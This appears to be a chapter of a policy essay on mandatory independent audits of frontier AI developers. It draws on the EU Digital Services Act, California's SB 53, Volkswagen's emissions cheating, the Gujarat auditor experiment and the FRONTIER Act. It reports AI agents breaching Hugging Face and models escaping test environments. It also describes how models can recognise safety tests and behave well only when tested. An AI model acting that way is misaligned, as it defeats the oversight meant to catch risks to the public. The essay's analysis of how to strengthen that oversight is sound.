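The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest large-scale precedent for mandatory AI audits. It requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The Commission names each covered service on a public list, so companies can't quietly decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Amazon and Zalando challenged their listings, and both lost in the EU's General Court in 2025. The first audit reports on the original 19 services, run by companies such as Google, Meta, TikTok and X, came out in late 2024. Unlike in New York, a missing report would have been obvious. This is good evidence that a mandate can get a small, known group of powerful companies audited.

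It is less clear how much the audits achieve. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, examined the audit rules before the first reports appeared. Platforms must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes, but the law largely lets them choose how to assess their algorithms. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment, but judging whether it was diligent is much harder. Terzis and colleagues warned that large traditional audit firms could standardise the work until it resembled their existing business, and that tight deadlines and chains of subcontractors could weaken it further.

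Auditors rate a platform's compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments or negative, and a single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that failed one minor duty therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that failed most of its duties. Readers have to go through long reports to tell the two apart. An AI audit that gave only an overall pass or fail would have the same flaw.

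The Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, €120 million against X over its verification badges, advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had opened that investigation in December 2023, nearly a year before the first audit reports came out, so the audits can't have prompted the case, although they may help with later ones. For AI, this suggests that a government still needs its own investigators and legal powers even if every developer has an auditor.

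The comparison with AI has limits. Auditors of social networks examine services that millions of people can already see, and DSA rules also give approved researchers a way to get platforms' data. The most dangerous AI models, however, may be ones that a company uses only internally.

### The first year of SB 53

According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, California's SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks to guide later policy, because legislators risk choosing the wrong rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait.

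The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an early test of California's SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the breach did not meet the law's threshold for incident reports. It caused no deaths or injuries, nobody stole OpenAI's weights, and the damage was nowhere near the $1 billion that the law treats as catastrophic, so OpenAI had no duty under the law to tell the state.

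The size of the fine made no difference here, because F applies only if there is a violation. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. That bill's definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, so the breach would have been more likely to qualify. Legislators had also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 from SB 53 to address opposition, according to the Assembly's analysis.

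The gap did not last unnoticed. By late August, OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen a law it had once opposed, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations that go well beyond disclosure:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which would no longer write their own.
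- Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare a verified way to shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

The legislature may not adopt these proposals, but they would address vague promises, because an auditor would check a company against the state's standard as well as the company's own.

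SB 53's first year showed legislators where the law was too narrow, so supporters can say it did its job as a first step. But the most important evidence came from sources other than reports made under the law. The governor's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The state's annual total of critical safety incidents could miss most or all of these because of how the law currently defines such an incident.

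One year is also too short to judge the law's main effect, which should be on how carefully developers test their models. A framework on a company's website doesn't show whether staff follow it.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

If a state sets the standard and the test, companies can't comply by promising less. They can still cheat, as Volkswagen did for years.

Starting with its 2009 models, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the full emissions controls during the test and weakened them on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars, which it said emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides as a result. Volkswagen soon acknowledged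 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The official test missed the fraud because Volkswagen knew exactly how the test was run. Outsiders found it by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, drove three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit.

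Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and issued a recall that did little. It admitted the truth only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. None of the three state AI laws requires approval before release, so American regulators have no comparable way to press a developer that gives evasive answers.

The case also shows why a very large fine may not deter cheating. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, not counting compensation to owners. But a manager who had put the chance of discovery at 1% would have calculated an expected penalty of $43 million, or about $90 for each car in the notice. Using unpredictable tests to raise the chance of discovery would probably have deterred cheating more than a larger fine.

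An AI developer could do much as Volkswagen did, by training a model to recognise a required safety test and behave well on it. This might also happen unintentionally, because models can learn to recognise tests, as the work on test awareness shows. A regulator should therefore keep some questions secret, change them often and compare test results with behaviour in real use. Outsiders with an ordinary account can run a version of the road test on any public model. They can't do this for a model that stays inside the company, and they lack a measure of danger as clear as grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

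### Crash recorders in cars

Most new cars contain an *event data recorder*, which saves the speed, braking and other details from the seconds around a crash. It is an almost pure example of an auditing hook, because investigators can't recreate those seconds afterwards.

American carmakers put event data recorders in almost all new cars without a law requiring them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed requiring them in 2012 but withdrew the proposal in 2019. By its count, 99.6% of new light vehicles from model year 2017 had recorders that met its standard. The EU made recorders compulsory for new types of car in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024.

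In the earlier model's terms, k was small because the airbag system already had most of the sensors and memory needed for recording. The data also helped the makers improve airbags and defend themselves in lawsuits. If a developer can add logs to an AI agent just as cheaply, and uses them to fix faults, it may not need a mandate either. Developers have less reason to keep records of training decisions or ignored warnings voluntarily, because those records help them less and can hurt them more. The proposed mandate may also have encouraged some carmakers to act before 2019.

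The EU requires every new car to have a recorder, but it limits what the data can be used for. To protect privacy, EU law bars the recorder from storing anything that identifies the car or its owner, and lets authorities use the data only for research and analysis of accidents. In the US, lawyers often use recorder data to argue about who caused a specific crash. Legislators writing a logging duty for AI also have to decide whether the logs should serve as evidence in individual cases, since logs designed only for studying general patterns may be useless for proving what happened in one of them.

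The American approach was also only partly voluntary. A 2006 NHTSA rule let carmakers leave the recorder out, but any recorder they installed had to capture a standard set of data and survive a crash test, and they had to make sure a tool for reading the data was commercially available. An AI law could similarly leave logging optional while requiring any developer that logs its agents' actions to use a common format and give auditors a way to read it. This would help most where developers already keep good logs for their own purposes, but it would give a developer worried about what its logs might reveal another reason not to keep them.

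## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An audit can be worthless if the auditor is afraid of losing the client, even when the developer keeps good records and has a legal duty to open them. Audited firms usually choose and pay their auditors and decide whether to rehire them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every third-party audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

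### What honesty can cost an auditor

An auditor that cares only about money will soften a critical report when

dV > qL

where d is how much an honest report would raise the chance of losing the client, V is the future profit from that client, q is the chance that someone will expose a softened report, and L is what the auditor would then lose.

Suppose V is $1 million, d is 0.6, q is 0.05 and L is $5 million. An honest report has an expected cost of $600,000 and a softened one $250,000, so the auditor softens the report. The auditor can do this without lying, by asking easier questions, accepting a weak explanation or calling a serious lapse minor.

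*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence of this from other industries. Car owners are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that gave them an unfavourable result. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient towards firms they had inspected before. Selling other services to the client raises V. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as audits. Andersen's fear of losing this business probably contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

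When an audit is voluntary, the developer can also control what the auditor examines and what happens to the report. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped frame the questions for its own audit. The audit of HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, covered the documentation of only one of its assessments, and HireVue made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the results. A developer can also keep a critical report private, much as the HMOs with the worst scores tended to stop publishing them.

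A developer that is legally required to get an audit can still look for a lenient auditor. It may even care less about the auditor's reputation than a developer that volunteers for an audit. A volunteer usually wants to persuade customers or critics, who may ignore an auditor known for leniency. A developer that only wants to satisfy the law gets the same legal credit from a lenient auditor, often for less money. A mandate can therefore produce many poor audits, as one did in the Indian state of Gujarat.

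### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor measures air and water pollution in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. A plant could use the same audit firm for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

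In 2009, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly placed about half of the plants under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
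3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later, and arrived unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

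Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old rules, whose auditors didn't expect them. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but the repeat readings found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

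The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, when the repeat readings found 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from more honest firms joining the new system.

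About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network behind the project, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The improvement came mainly from water pollutants and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The size of the average effect is somewhat uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

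The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases, so an honest audit posed little risk to them.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this part mattered. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee.

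### The independence rules now in law

Illinois and California have dealt with the most obvious conflicts of interest. SB 315, which the Illinois General Assembly passed, requires audits and bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It also bars any payment that depends on the audit's results.

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, the auditors that the state will designate (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

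| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors covered | Those that do the required annual audit | Those that audit controls needed to comply with state law | Those the state designates |
| Who selects and pays | The developer | Not specified, so normally the company under audit | Normally the company under assessment |
| Pay tied to results | Banned | No separate ban, but the general independence rule probably covers it | Banned |
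| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence | No operational or management dependence; auditors must manage conflicts |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Banned | No specific rule |
| Job moves | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit; nobody who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months | No specific rule |
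| Penalty for the auditor | None in the act | Removal from the registry | Suspension or loss of designation |

Under all three laws, a company can still choose its auditor, pay it and replace it next time. A ban on pay tied to results stops this year's fee from depending on what the auditor finds, but the auditor may care more about the profit from later years. The EU's Digital Services Act works in much the same way, but it limits a platform to ten consecutive years with one auditor and bars that auditor from selling the platform related consulting services for a year before and after the audit.

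AB 1405 has the most detailed rules, but legislators weakened one of them. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bans job talks only while the auditor is working on the audit. An auditor can therefore apply to the company the week after signing the report, and one who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient.

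Illinois relies almost entirely on penalties for developers. SB 315 itself does not punish an auditor for knowingly signing a false report, although fraud or other laws might apply.

### Applying Gujarat's reforms to AI

Illinois could assign auditors at random with little new administration. Large frontier developers will have to register with the state from 2027, so officials will know which companies need an auditor. They could then pick each company's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms. An AI auditor needs longer to learn a client's systems than an engineer needs to measure smoke, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings. If the assignment lasted three years and the developer couldn't end it early, the auditor could use what it learned without worrying about losing the client.

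Central payment would also be fairly simple. SB 315 already charges each large developer a share of the state's costs of administering the act, and the state could collect audit fees the same way. Those fees would have to cover the cost of honest audits, which the price in Gujarat's old market did not.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later. For AI, a second team could rerun some of the auditor's tests if the developer had kept the exact version of the model. It could also check that the meeting minutes cited in the report exist. If an audit contained 50 such checkable items and the auditor had misreported five, a team that picked ten at random would have a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five.

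Honest experts may disagree about whether a company's safety officer has real authority, so a second review cannot settle the question. If the state paid auditors for accuracy on such questions, it would reward them for guessing what the checkers would say. The state should therefore tie pay to accuracy only for the parts of an audit that have a clear right answer.

Honest reports also need consequences. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities at least once to about one plant in ten. Illinois can impose only small fines, so a truthful audit may change little there unless customers, investors or courts act on it.

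### Too few auditors

Gujarat's experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, but far fewer organisations could audit frontier AI. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understands.

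A shortage of qualified auditors weakens almost every safeguard. If only four firms are qualified and each can work for one developer at a time, six developers can't all have an auditor at once, and there are few firms to assign at random. A regulator would also hesitate to suspend one of the four, and L would fall because the auditors would know this.

Strict independence rules shrink the supply of auditors further, since many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a company that builds them. AB 1405's 12-month rule seems a reasonable compromise because it keeps people from auditing work they were recently responsible for at their old employer but lets them audit its competitors.

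Rotating auditors has a similar drawback. Chiodo worries that evaluators embedded in a company will go to staff drinks and make friends there, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Replacing them regularly would help, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. Raji and colleagues found the evidence on compulsory rotation mixed for this reason. A company could instead keep the same audit firm but replace the person who leads the audit, as American law requires for financial audits.

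Accountants could add to the supply of auditors. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accounting firms have many staff and long experience with confidential records. They are well suited to checking whether a developer followed its release procedure, but they would need specialists to judge whether a weapons-related test of a model was too easy.

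### Checking the auditors

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Clients still choose and pay their auditors, so the board works mainly by raising the chance that a bad audit is caught and the penalty if it is. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the board could inspect did better work than auditors it couldn't. Most of the second group audited foreign companies, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

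An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a commission to set standards for AI audits and procedures for suspending auditors, according to a California Assembly analysis. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, said industry experts, academics and public officials would sit on the commission. The final laws gave the work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency.

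That agency may investigate a registered auditor after receiving a complaint, but AB 1405 doesn't require it to inspect auditors' work routinely. A company pleased with a lenient report has no reason to complain. The public may never see the report, because the auditor doesn't have to give it to anyone but the company. Most of the useful complaints will probably come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation.

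The law requires records that a future overseer could use. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their conclusions for at least ten years, and each report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's access. The main obstacle to oversight may be money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, and routine inspections would presumably cost more.

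Unpaid outside researchers offer another check. They have no client to lose, and they can notice things that official testers miss. The US government regularly tested facial recognition but ignored differences between demographic groups for years, until academic research drew attention to them. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men.

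Companies have sometimes responded to such research with legal threats. Raji and colleagues describe a cease-and-desist order against New York University researchers who were studying Facebook's advertising, and threats from Instagram against the German group AlgorithmWatch. Legislators could protect researchers who test systems in good faith, and give approved ones better access, as the EU does for large online platforms. Outsiders still could not examine most internal models, but they could repeat some of a paid auditor's tests on public products as a cheap back-check.

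### False reassurance

The German Marshall Fund warns that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it can distract from harm or even excuse it. One of its examples is an outside privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google several times in the same period, including in cases suggesting it had broken wiretapping laws. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals. Illinois's audits will measure developers largely against their own safety frameworks, so an audit could be just as reassuring when the framework is weak.

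An honest auditor doesn't fully solve this problem. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors' final report in 2020 was scathing, which shows that an auditor chosen by the company can be independent in practice. But Facebook said it would not make every change they recommended, and nobody could compel it to. It could still cite the audit as evidence that it took civil rights seriously.

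Supporters of early audits reply that auditors gain experience by doing audits, and that people who write standards need to see which methods work. Waiting until the field is ready could take a long time, because few people will train for a job that hardly anyone pays for. Miranda Bogen of CDT told CIO Dive in September 2026 that California's laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

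Gujarat's history partly supports both sides. The old system ran for 13 years before the experiment and still produced false reports, so experience alone did not fix it. But the system did create certified auditors, a standard report and colleges that could repeat the measurements, and the reform needed all three. The false reports may have misled few officials, since the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that they were unreliable. A polished report on a famous AI developer could mislead many more people.

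Legislators could reduce that danger with little added burden by requiring each published report to state who chose the auditor, how much the developer paid it that year for all services, and how long they have worked together. Illinois requires the auditor to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't specifically require it to disclose any of these facts. A reader who learned that an auditor was in its sixth year with a developer and earned half its income from that developer would know to treat a favourable conclusion with caution.

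## Laws that reward voluntary audits, and developers that ask for mandates

A legislature can make voluntary audits worth more without requiring them. California did this in September 2026 with SB 813, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the text on GovBuddy, no developer has to hire an IVO. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts to help identify standards. Virginia may follow. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a new law there directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme for IVOs.

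Under SB 813, a voluntary audit can help a developer defend itself in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Judges might well have admitted this evidence anyway, because it bears on whether the company took reasonable care, so the clause mostly removes doubt about whether it is admissible. A developer is not liable merely for ignoring a standard.

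### What an audit is worth in court

Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that its model will cause a harm leading to a $200 million lawsuit. Without an audit it has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is $5 million. A favourable audit would cut its chance of losing by 10 percentage points. An unfavourable one, which the other side could probably obtain, would raise it by 30. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of an unfavourable audit, the audit's value in court is

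0.05 × $200 million × (0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.30) = $0.6 million

That would cover a limited audit at $500,000, but not one at the second assurance level, which Brundage and colleagues priced at $1 million or more. If juries can't distinguish between the two, the developer has a reason to buy the cheaper one. A developer that sees a 30% chance of an unfavourable result would expect an audit to lose it $200,000 in court, so it would refuse even a free one.

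The calculation leaves out the benefit of fixing what the auditor finds. If repairs cut the chance of harm from 5% to 4%, the developer would save another $1 million, with or without SB 813. The state's designation may also be useful outside court, since insurers and government buyers could ask for an audit by an IVO without judging auditors themselves.

### Liability shields

The state could offer a much larger reward by making the audit conclusive, so that an audited developer owes nothing. In the example, this protection would be worth the full $5 million. If any audit were enough to earn it, even the developer that expected an unfavourable report would want to be audited.

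The objection is that a shield for a shallow audit makes developers less careful. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would cut the chance of harm from 5% to 2%. Without a shield, the safeguard saves the developer $3 million in expected damages, so the developer pays for it. A shield removes that saving. If the developer then skips the safeguard, and the $200 million reflects the real damage, other people bear an extra $6 million in expected harm without compensation.

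A shield would also make it safer for a company to hire a bad auditor, because it would remove the threat of a lawsuit. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that under the Illinois law, only that uncertain threat will eventually discourage a company from choosing a rubber-stamp auditor.

Supporters of shields can reply that the law should attach conditions to them. If the auditor must confirm that the safeguard is in place, a developer that skips the safeguard loses the shield and again faces $5 million in expected damages. The law could also limit the shield to risks that the audit covered, set a minimum level of access for the auditor, and withdraw protection if the developer misled the auditor or later changed the model substantially.

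These conditions would solve the problem for known safeguards, but they can't cover dangers that the standard's writers didn't foresee. A developer that remains liable has a reason to look for those dangers itself. Capping damages would weaken that reason. If damages were capped at half, the safeguard in the example would save the developer $1.5 million, less than it costs. A better compromise might be to presume that an audited developer took reasonable care but let the injured person prove otherwise.

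WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI once supported an Illinois bill that would have let AI labs avoid liability for catastrophic harm. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, later called its blanket support for the bill an oversight and said OpenAI had never supported the liability protection itself.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California for protection from regulation rather than from lawsuits. Its letter, quoted by PYMNTS, urged the state to treat developers as compliant with state law if they had joined a parallel framework such as the EU's voluntary code of practice. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, objects to treating such arrangements as equivalent to enforceable state law. The objection is sound if the substitute has weaker penalties or requires less evidence, because a developer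 could then join it mainly to avoid the stricter rule.

### Protection for outside researchers

Legislators can encourage voluntary checks by outsiders as well as by hired auditors. Some companies have threatened researchers with legal action, and a developer can close the account of anyone whose test questions break its terms of use. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But a company can still sue, and a test for racial bias or weapons advice may not count as security research.

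A statute could protect people who test systems in good faith from lawsuits and account closures. In return, researchers would have to report dangerous flaws to the developer first, avoid taking anyone's private data and withhold details that would help an attacker. Good faith would be hard to establish, since a person looking for weapons instructions could claim to be a researcher. Registering risky tests in advance with a university or public body would help, although it might exclude some capable people who work alone.

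SB 813 doesn't include any such protection. Such a protection would complement voluntary audits well, because a developer gains less by not looking for problems if outsiders are free to find them.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered combining required audits with limits on state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Overriding state law in this way is called *preemption*.

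Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because courts would probably read the ban broadly and it could block stronger state laws from 2027 to 2029, when the risks might be greater. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the ban.

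In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It sorts developers into three tiers, and each developer also has the duties of any tiers below its own. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
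| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a federally licensed IVO to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois, but the auditor would have an explicit right of access to staff and systems as well as documents. The IVO would have the more ambitious task of judging whether a developer controls catastrophic risk well enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. It could therefore object to a weak promise even if the developer had kept it. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer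 couldn't edit the report first.

Very large developers would still choose their own IVO. King thinks competition would reward good ones, because no developer wants an IVO that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer may find a lenient IVO quick and cheap, as plants found lenient auditors in Gujarat's old audit market.

The bill mainly tries to deter leniency by requiring the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives the IVO a strong reason to put serious doubts in writing. The threat is weaker for rare disasters, since a lenient IVO might work for years before anything exposed its mistakes.

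Developers could be fined up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. In the earlier example, a developer gained about $19 million by launching a week early without a promised test. If that violation lasted 30 days, the maximum fine would be $30 million, enough to deter the developer if it thought it had at least a 63% chance of being caught. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

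One serious flaw is that officials could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. King wants them to be able to do both. This restriction already matters because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, as Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in December.

#### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. The effect on existing laws in California, New York and Illinois is less clear, because the ban covers "new" obligations but Trahan's summary names those three laws as examples of what the clause targets.

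The timing matters a great deal if the bill also displaces existing laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that preemption would start immediately and never expire, while the new audit market would take years to build. Federal incident reporting could start up to six months after enactment, and the framework and audit duties after a year. IVO assessments might not start for 18 months or longer, because officials would have six months to write the licensing rules and developers would have another year after the first suitable IVO was licensed.

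California could therefore lose its framework requirement for a year before a federal one replaced it. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes frontier AI auditing, praised the bill in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. That seems an easy change, and it would remove much of the objection while keeping a single national standard.

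### What OpenAI and Anthropic have supported

Both companies endorsed Illinois's SB 315, and Anthropic told WIRED it was the first AI lab to do so. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators amended the bill partly in response to requests from Anthropic, a state agency, Senate Republicans and an advocacy group. The amendments clarified who could conduct audits, protected confidential information and moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028. It isn't clear which of these changes Anthropic requested.

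Much of the wider industry opposed the audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, lists NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents. It also reports that New York first passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but removed it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. The report doesn't name the companies responsible, so it is not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic had the clause removed.

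OpenAI announced its support for SB 813 on September 9, the day the governor signed it, which was too late to help the bill through the legislature. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills it was now backing, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

Six days later, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the audit requirement. It was the company's first endorsement of a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Anthropic's position on SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act is less clear. When it endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic argued that the real choice was between developing rules thoughtfully then and developing them reactively later.

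### Why a company would ask for rules

OpenAI's wish for a single standard explains most of its record. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). When Congress stalled, Lehane began lobbying for similar laws in a "critical mass" of states, which Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) describes as a backup plan. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane warned that a "patchwork" would divert resources from safety.

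The three state laws differ fairly little so far. They share most of their definitions, and a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Companies have more to gain from stopping future state laws than from overriding the current ones, especially since California's governor proposed state-set safety standards in November. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* predicted in April that large technology companies might accept some federal rules in exchange for uniformity and protection from liability.

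OpenAI has given some evidence against this explanation. In September, Lehane urged states to keep legislating until Congress acts and wrote that harmonising rules shouldn't mean freezing them. OpenAI also supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. A better test would be whether it supports a federal audit mandate that lets states require more.

A mandate also binds competitors. Lehane wants the law to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI had already begun doing for its Astra model. Such a rule adds little to OpenAI's costs but might add a lot to those of a less careful rival. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) observes that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind. Still, a company can have a selfish reason to support a useful rule, especially if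 it benefits from being transparent only when its rivals are too.

Credibility is another plausible motive. Lehane argues that technical leadership will matter little if people don't trust AI enough to adopt it. OpenAI also needed trust more urgently because its agents had breached Hugging Face that summer. A law that the company can't withdraw should reassure outsiders more than another voluntary promise. But the jump in capabilities and the breach happened around the same time, so we can't tell from the timing which one changed OpenAI's position.

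Mandatory audits would place an uneven but small burden on developers, and most start-ups are exempt. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above Illinois's $500 million threshold, and 0.01% for one earning $10 billion. This makes the common suspicion that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford less convincing for audits. The suspicion would be more serious if Congress lowered the thresholds or allowed only a few expensive firms to conduct audits.

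Legislators can accept OpenAI's support for audits and reject its preferred terms on state law without working out which motive matters most.

### Government standards or self-regulation

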